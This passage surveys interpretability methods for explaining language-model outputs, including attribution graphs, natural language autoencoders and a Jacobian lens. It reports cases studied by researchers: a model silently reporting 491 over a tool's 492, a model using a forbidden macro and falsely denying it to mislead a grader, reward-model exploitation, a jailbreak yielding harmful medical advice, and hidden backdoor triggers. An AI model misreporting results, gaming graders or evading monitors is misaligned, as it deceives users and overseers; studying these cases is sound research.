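The error terms contain whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a stricter replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a reader can trace back to the prompt rather than to an error term. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer transcoders, although the two graphs had almost the same completeness score.

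Error terms matter most where an explanation would be especially useful. In one example, a user asked, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for code to steal passwords, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder's training data contained little text of this kind, which is probably why it imitated the model so badly.

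ADAG, Arora and colleagues' system, avoids this problem by leaving the model's calculation unchanged. It follows influence through the original neurons, so it needs no imitation of the model and no error terms. Researchers disagree about whether neurons are good enough for this purpose. Arora and colleagues cite a finding that circuits made of neurons are about as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures, but they measured how well a limited set of active neurons could reproduce the model's calculations and how easily the neurons could be interpreted, not how many neurons a circuit requires.

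Neither approach explains attention. Holding the attention weights constant simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out why the model attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Their graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but it leaves out the explanation a reader would want, which is that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Older methods could show this.

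The same gap makes the graph for a multiple-choice question almost useless. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature for text that follows "(B)", which was active on the correct answer, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features that seem to mark correct options and showed by intervention that these matter, but the rest of their account is conjecture. ADAG has the same limitation, because it also leaves out how the queries and keys produced the attention weights.

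The graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity decided the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the model makes up an answer about someone it knows only by name, researchers therefore need to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so researchers need to narrow the search. Ameisen and colleagues did this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active for at least one of the two. This method works when researchers already suspect what to compare.

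### Features that split, and features that change

A feature can be narrower than its label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each feature promoting "during" was active on only some of them. The features were even narrower in larger transcoders, which researchers call feature splitting. A larger transcoder leaves less computation in the error terms but breaks concepts into more pieces.

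Sometimes a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that stayed inactive on "short" because a feature for that word was active instead. A reader who relied on the label "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

The features also depend on the training run. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers train the same kind of sparse autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Two teams could therefore draw different graphs of the same answer without either making a mistake, which adds to the problem that several explanations can pass the same tests. Madsen and colleagues cite a more troubling result,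 in which sparse autoencoders with random features did as well as trained ones on some standard measures.

The swap from Texas to California shows that a group of features can be useful even if its members are too narrow or somewhat arbitrary, because the test depends on whether the group as a whole plays the predicted role. But people formed the groups by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could replace human judgement.

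### Automating the labels

Even experts with good data mislabel features. In their study of mental addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers. Researchers can't test every case of a behaviour like refusal, so a similar mistake there would be harder to notice.

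Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to do the grouping and labelling automatically. For each neuron in a graph, the system calculates how much of its activity came from each word of the prompt and how much it raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. It then groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model writes a description of each group from its profile, and a second model predicts the profile from only the description and the texts. ADAG rates the description by how closely this prediction matches the real profile.

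Tracing influence back to the prompt matters because people usually label a feature from the words near where it is active, and those words may not explain why it is active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

On the state-capitals task, Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with human ones for eight groups of neurons. The scores are correlations between the predicted and real profiles, rounded to two decimals, where 1 is a perfect match:

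| Group | What activates it: human | What activates it: automatic | What it promotes: human | What it promotes: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic descriptions were about as good as the human ones at capturing what activates a group, and better at capturing what it promotes. The comparison somewhat favours ADAG, because it writes several descriptions and keeps the best-scoring one. A good score shows only that a description matches the calculated profile on these prompts, so researchers still need to test the profile itself by intervention.

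Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find groups of neurons behind a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training discourages. This jailbreak got the model to give harmful medical advice, and they could change that behaviour by altering the groups. This suggests that ADAG can do more than rediscover circuits that people had already described, but it isn't fully automatic because a person still chooses how many groups it forms.

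### Do the arrows match real effects?

An arrow's strength comes from the replacement model, so changing a feature in the original model may have a different effect. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the sizes of the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs had assigned, which is reasonably good for a graph used to form hypotheses. One layer after an intervention, the two models changed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Predictions about long chains of features are therefore less reliable than predictions about neighbouring features.

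A more direct approach is to find the important parts of a model by intervening from the start. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a score for every component, such as an attention head or a neuron. At each training step, their program draws a random number k and leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components as they are. It replaces the others, partly or wholly, with their values on a contrasting prompt:

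*value used = α × the component's own value + (1 − α) × its value on the contrasting prompt*

Here α is close to 1 for components with high scores and close to 0 for those with low scores. An algorithm adjusts the scores so that the model keeps giving its original answer. Because k keeps changing, this produces a single ranking from which researchers can extract a circuit of any size, and each larger circuit contains all the smaller ones.

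Arora and colleagues tested the method on a public benchmark with 12 combinations of task and model, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is an average of faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. Faithfulness compares a circuit's lead for the right answer with the full model's. Circuits that matched the full model exactly at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that many of the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model did. The researchers point out this weakness and add a measure of how often the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, with more weight on small circuits.

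The method can also rank a model's parameters. When the team restored 1 percent of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's parameters to their values before post-training, the model largely stopped refusing requests and kept its other abilities. The result indicates where post-training stored the tendency to refuse, but it does not explain why the model refused any particular request.

The method has two drawbacks for tracing a single answer. It learns from a set of paired prompts, so its ranking of components applies to the task as a whole, and the model may have used a different mechanism for any one answer. It also doesn't describe what each component does.

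### From one token to a whole answer

An attribution graph explains one token, so an answer of 500 tokens needs up to 500 graphs, each with its own error terms, labels and tests. Some tokens will be too predictable to be worth tracing, but researchers have to decide which ones.

Researchers also have to connect the graphs for different tokens. When the model writes token 300, it takes the first 299 as input, including those it wrote itself. If the trace leads back to one of the model's own tokens, such as token 120, the researcher has to trace that token as well, and so on back to the prompt.

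Lindsey and colleagues shortened the tracing by choosing one decisive token. The model trained to please biased scoring systems often added an unrequested verse after a poem, and they traced only the word "And" at the start of one such verse. Suppressing the bias features there reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. This method works if an answer has an obvious turning point, but a long legal or medical argument may not have one.

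Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with the links between the parts of an answer. Their framework, CAGE, also builds a graph, but the nodes are pieces of text and not features. To keep the calculation manageable, they usually work with sentences. For each sentence of the answer, an existing method estimates how much it depended on every earlier sentence, in both the prompt and the answer. CAGE drops the negative estimates, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and passes influence along the chain:

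*total influence of prompt sentence p on answer sentence t = direct influence of p on t + sum over earlier answer sentences g of (direct influence of g on t × total influence of p on g)*

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, P1 and P2. The model first writes an intermediate step that depends 90 percent on P1 and 10 percent on P2. Its conclusion depends 70 percent on that step, 10 percent directly on P1 and 20 percent directly on P2. P2 looks twice as important as P1 if we count only direct influence. If we also count influence through the intermediate step, P1 has a total influence of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and P2 has 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

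Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that required several steps of reasoning. Compared with methods that count only direct influence, CAGE improved faithfulness by up to 40 percent on average, and by 134 percent in the best case. It can also mislead, because it ignores negative influence and so gives no weight to a sentence that made the conclusion less likely. Walker and Ewetz excluded negative values because they made the totals unstable.

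They also state that CAGE follows influence in a simplified way and does not directly read the model's internal computation. It can show that a conclusion depended on an earlier sentence, but not which features used that sentence. When explaining a long answer, CAGE may be most useful for finding the few places where an attribution graph would be worth the effort.

### Models trained to use labelled concepts

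Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model whose final scores are a sum of named concepts plus a remainder, avoids much of the labelling work because its developers chose the labels before training. Madsen and colleagues built a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to mark where each concept occurs. After using it to annotate more than a trillion tokens, they trained Steerling-8B to predict the concepts as well as the text.

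Many researchers expect such constraints to make a model less capable. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained models of various sizes with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder.

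The full model has 8 billion parameters, about 4 percent of them in the concept layer. On average, its benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of openly available models of similar size, whose training used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Part of that gap could be due to the smaller training budget, so the paired models are better evidence of the concept layer's effect on performance. Guide Labs produced all these results itself and measured interpretability with its own metrics. The results do not show that the trend continues in models far larger than 8 billion parameters.

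Steerling-8B also depends on people having thought of the right concepts. Anything outside the library has to be represented in the remainder or under an existing label that doesn't fit it. The layers below the concept layer are ordinary, so a researcher who wants to know why a concept was active has to trace the computation as in any other model.

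## Translating internal activations into words

Attribution graphs and Steerling-8B both rely on labels for separate concepts. Another approach is to train a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such a method, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text rather than a list of feature strengths.

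### From numbers to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The activation verbalizer gets a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a token's embedding would normally go, and generates a description. The activation reconstructor receives only this description and calculates an activation from it.

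Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the rebuilding error:

*loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²*

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between them: subtract matching entries, square the differences and add them up. To put the error on a readable scale, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

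*fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²*

The fraction is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If the loss were 0.15 and guessing the average gave an error of 0.50, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never processed a late-layer activation in place of an embedding. The researchers therefore first cut off passages at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. They train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the fraction is 0.3 to 0.4. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer more for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activations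 more accurately, which raises the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text, without access to any activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer learned from these summaries to write as if reporting a model's thoughts, so this style is not evidence that a description is accurate.

The loss does not require readable text either. In some early runs without the imitation stage, the descriptions became garbled while the fraction kept rising. The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code in normal-looking sentences. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The fraction fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary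 meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations probably held, such as traits of the user that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores on five such tests rose during training, though sometimes only a little. On one, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent. The tests show that the descriptions became more informative, but they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the prompt would miss, because a language model that read only the prompt would probably do well on all five.

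### An English prompt answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation, which touched on suicide and mentioned vodka, the model answered in Russian, and someone reading the transcript might have attributed the switch to the mention of vodka.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on tokens throughout the conversation. Before the word "vodka" appeared, the descriptions repeatedly referred to a user whose real first language was Russian, not English. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

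They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming foreign languages at random.

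The model seemed to focus too much on the user's supposed native language, often before the prompt offered any plausible clue to it. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the matching responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of an English prompt's original language and respond in that language. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

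This case mainly answers "why did it say that?" as a question about training data. It also partly explains the prompt's role, since the model did not need the word "vodka" to switch languages. The internal steps are less clear, because the descriptions do not show which details of the prompt made the model represent the user as Russian, or how that representation changed the language of the reply.

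The conclusion is fairly convincing because it does not depend on the descriptions being accurate. The researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look, then tested the idea by changing the prompt and inspecting the data. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would better test whether those examples caused the behaviour.

### Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492

In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one example, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also required it to report results accurately.

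The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool, and later used that answer instead of the tool's result. They also referred to deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

They checked this account with attribution graphs. In the graphs, features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool returned anything. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the earlier calculation had the stronger effect.

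In this case, researchers can answer both the question about internal steps and the contrastive question of why the model wrote 491 rather than 492. The graphs support the first part of the account well because they don't depend on a second model's prose. They do not test the claim that the model noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. They also don't explain why the model failed to tell the user about the conflict, which is probably what an auditor would most want to know.

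### Editing a description to change the output

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description and converting it back into an activation should change the output predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the rhyming couplet in which earlier work had found signs of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

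The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, d. They then added this direction to the model's own activation at the line break:

*new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖*

The number α sets the strength of the change relative to the activation's size, ‖h‖. Subtracting one rebuilt activation from the other cancels much of the rebuilding error they share.

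At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried a more direct method, replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The team suggests that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost when the activation is rebuilt.

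The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised, without adding any number for the model to repeat. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction.

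This is better evidence that a description can capture a belief that influences the answer. But small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the effect did not seem to occur in the publicly available version of the service.

### False claims about the prompt

The description of the rabbit couplet also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. To check for such inventions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary texts and judge whether each text supported them. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the rebuilding improved.

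In the descriptions, claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations or other details. For example, a description might correctly give the theme as records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, but wrongly say that the passage cites a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were at least related to the text.

To see how much each claim contributed to the reconstruction, the researchers deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually increased the error more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. This may partly explain why training does not remove false claims. Naming the wrong chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the verbalizer can be rewarded for it. Within individual descriptions, the differences were too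 noisy to identify which claims were false.

Repetition is a more practical guide to accuracy. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims which recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. But the ten descriptions are not independent, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all. Any systematic bias would therefore recur as well.

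### Claims about the model's thinking

Readers can check a description's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they rarely have a similar way to check its claims about the model's thinking, which are usually the reason for using the method. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to avoid using macros but used one anyway, and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model regarded this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. A reader can confirm from the script that the model used a macro and falsely denied it, but cannot confirm the motive that way.

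Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the descriptions revealed that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. That claim is too strong if the descriptions are the only evidence for the motive. The summary later warns that errors like the invented white jacket could also affect claims about internal reasoning, and recommends confirming findings with other methods.

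Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it could add its own inferences to the description. Given an activation that indicates a broken rule and a false statement, it could write that the target model intended to deceive, even if the target model had represented no such intention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could describe things the activation does not contain. They speculate that it does this less than a model that reads the whole conversation would, because it receives only one activation at a time.

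In one auditing experiment, a natural language autoencoder made an AI agent more successful, but the agent still failed in most attempts. Anthropic had the agent investigate the model that other researchers had trained to get high scores from biased reward models, the one that recommended chocolate for soup. The agent succeeded if it found the common cause of the model's odd habits. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools.

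The descriptions sometimes linked a habit to "known reward model biases", although the autoencoder's training texts contained nothing about these biases. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it could have drawn on what that model had already learned about the biases instead of reading it from the activation. One result suggests that the activation did matter. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward models behind them, and earlier research had also failed to find features for these biases at later layers.

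Researchers can also create situations in which a model should be more or less likely to hold a certain belief, then check whether the descriptions change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's unstated recognition that it is being tested. Such tests can support a type of claim across many prompts, but any single description may still be wrong.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin call for reliable benchmarks that are hard to game. They work on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools that collaborated with Anthropic on the release. Neuronpedia hosts versions of the method for two openly available models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so outside researchers can examine it without access to Claude. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 500-token answer would take about 250,000 tokens. Researchers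 therefore usually have to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle also reads an activation and writes text, but it answers a researcher's question, such as "What language is this text in?" Developers train oracles on activations from conversations where they already know the answer. For example, if an assistant was instructed to talk about quantum mechanics, the developers can ask the oracle what the topic is and check its reply.

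Asking an oracle questions suits researchers who know what they are looking for. In the Russian case they did not, and it is hard to think of a question that would have led them to the model's early fixation on the user's native language. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian may answer "yes" because that is plausible, whatever the activation contains. A description that mentions Russian without being asked is somewhat better evidence.

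Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording moved the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In one test, two questions about the same behaviour, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", led to different scores. The oracles also produced made-up explanations. For a response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's explanation was that the user had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable, which had nothing to do with the case.

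The comparison somewhat disadvantages oracles, because the team trained them on a single, narrow set of questions and answers. Oracles that started from a trained verbalizer did better than those that had not been trained to read activations. But a simpler preparation that used less compute, in which the model learned to reproduce the tokens before an activation, was often about as good, so the results do not show that autoencoder training is the best preparation for an oracle.

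### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), also from Anthropic, the researchers calculate which words an activation makes the target model more likely to say, now or later, instead of having a second model write a description.

They do this with a Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in one vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. For an activation at a given layer, they work out the effect of small changes on the final-layer activations at the same token and all later ones. They then average over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

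*J = average of (change in final-layer activation / change in activation at this layer)*

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and score the result against every token in the vocabulary, as the model does in its last step. If one leaves out a rescaling step, this gives:

*lens scores = softmax(W × J × h)*

Here W contains the learned vectors of all the tokens. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output from its effect in one context.

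For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the activations, so the researchers could replace the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5.

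The lens takes little compute, and because it doesn't generate sentences, its output can't contain a made-up quotation. But its lists of words have to be interpreted too. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without showing how the model relates them, and a concept such as "prompt injection" appears only as separate words. Researchers can't make sense of some lists, particularly those from roughly the first third of the layers.

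Gurnee and colleagues also looked at a case much like the 491 example, in which a model silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one. The word "hiding" ranked high at the tool call, before the wrong result came back, and "secret" ranked high just after it. The team relates "hiding" to the instruction that tool calls were private. Without that context, a reader could easily take "hiding" as evidence of a plan to deceive.

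### Processing that the model does not put into words

At any one point, only about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that such a small set can express. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations, but it strongly affects some kinds of reasoning.

To test this, the researchers represented unstated steps such as "spider" without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when they held the relevant J-space values fixed.

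Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model read the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
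| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence was inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently had information about the language that it could use to continue the text without relying on the word "Spanish". An experiment with line length shows this more clearly. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing the forties with sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke lines.

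The team then suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at every token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the strongest version of the suppression. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less if it wrote out its working, perhaps because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

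The 90 percent of a model's processing that lies outside the J-space may still be possible to describe. The line length was outside the J-space in one task and inside it in another, so the same information can become available when a question requires it. The J-space also covers only concepts with single-token names. Natural language autoencoders rebuild well over half of the variation in the activations they describe, which suggests that text can convey much information outside the J-space. However, the two figures use different measures, so they cannot be compared directly.

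A model may still be unable to describe some of the information in its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. The model may be unable to name the trigger even if other interpretability methods can detect it. A description that mentions nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the model is free of such problems.

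The paper takes its name from a neuroscience theory that people become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory call the finding a landmark. They suspect that models, like people, may have a gap between how they reach a result and what they can report about it, but say there is not yet enough evidence.

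Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, are more cautious about whether the J-space forms a single system. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that seem to specialise in copying the J-space's contents from one token to another. Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive, because the reported averages could also come from heads that copy only fragments of those contents. According to the collection's introduction, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an openly available model.

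Researchers also cannot yet tell which tasks will use the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues chose tasks where the difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing seemed clear, and acknowledge that it is unclear for many tasks of practical interest. They warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour could become automatic, and the lens might then show no sign of it.

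## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts behaviour

Someone who has explained one output usually wants to predict what the model will do on prompts nobody has tried. Machine-learning researchers use the word "prediction" for anything a model produces, such as the next token. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the scientific sense, in which people derive an expectation from a theory and then check it. An explanation of a model helps predict its behaviour only if people can derive expectations from it that they can check.

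### Four things to predict

The effect of an intervention is the easiest thing to predict. After tracing why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", researchers expected that replacing the Texas features with California ones would produce "Sacramento", and it did. They knew the prompt, chose the change and could repeat the experiment.

Predicting whether a model will answer a new input correctly is harder. For example, a model may reliably name state capitals in English, but a user might want to know, before anyone checks the answer, whether it will also get them right in Turkish or when the question contains typing errors.

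Sometimes predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on knowing which rule it follows. Two rules can give the same answers on everything the model has seen but different answers elsewhere. For example, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either "doctor" or "male", and an input about a female doctor would show which. To forecast the model's behaviour, researchers have to identify its rule before anyone tests it on inputs where the two rules differ.

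Developers often train a finished model further and want to know how it will behave afterwards. Further training changes the parameters, so a mechanism that researchers found beforehand may no longer exist.

Success with interventions doesn't imply success at the other three tasks. Joshi and colleagues point out that an edit that makes a model refuse more often in tests may still fail against a new jailbreak, and its success doesn't show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism. Developers forecast some behaviour by testing outputs alone, so knowledge of the internals is worth the effort only if it improves on those forecasts.

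### Hempel's thesis

Philosophers of science have argued about the link between explanation and prediction since the 1940s. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim claimed in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that the two have the same structure. Both are arguments that derive an event from general laws and particular conditions:

*general laws + particular conditions → event*

On one view, explanation and prediction use the same argument and differ only in whether people give it after the event or before. For example, a metal rod grew longer because metals expand when heated and someone heated the rod. A person who knew that law and saw the rod being heated could have predicted the expansion.

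The thesis claims that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim has well-known counterexamples. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A surveyor can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

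Michael Scriven disputed the claim that explanations could have served as predictions. His example was paresis, a late complication of syphilis that develops only in people who were not treated. The infection therefore seems to explain why a patient has paresis. Yet most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so a doctor who knew only about the infection would have predicted that the patient wouldn't either. Hempel replied that the infection is then not an adequate explanation, because it doesn't show why this patient fell ill and others did not. He continued to hold that adequate explanations are potential predictions, but later treated it as an open question whether adequate predictions are potential explanations.

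In an attribution graph for "Austin", the connection weights between features serve as Hempel's laws, and the prompt, the attention weights and the error terms serve as his particular conditions. But the attention weights and error terms come from a single run and change with the prompt. The graph therefore predicts other outputs only if the same mechanism produces them, and it contains no information about whether it does. This assumption can fail after a small change in the question, as it did for the circuit that worked well on questions about the first item in a list but badly on questions about the eighth.

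### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

Huang and colleagues turned this condition into a method. They assume that a model that reliably answers a type of question uses some systematic procedure to do it. If researchers know the procedure from familiar prompts, they can check whether the model also uses it on an unfamiliar prompt. If it doesn't, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

They tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

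- the Mary-and-John task;
- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two given amounts;
- RAVEL, a test of factual recall;
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects;
- UnlearnHP, an instruction-following task based on Harry Potter.

Researchers know the mechanisms for the Mary-and-John task and PriceTag well, and those for the other three only in part.

Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. In the Mary-and-John task, interchange interventions on familiar prompts have already shown which directions in the activations record whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers now run a new prompt, for example one with names from another language, and save that part of the activation. They insert it into the runs of several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name,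 each of the familiar prompts should now produce its own first name:

*score = number of familiar prompts that give the implied answer / number of familiar prompts tried*

Suppose the researchers try ten familiar prompts and nine give the implied name. The score is 0.9, and they predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. If only five give that name, the activation probably doesn't hold a clear value for the variable, and the answer to the new prompt is suspect. The researchers can calculate the score without knowing the right answer to the new prompt.

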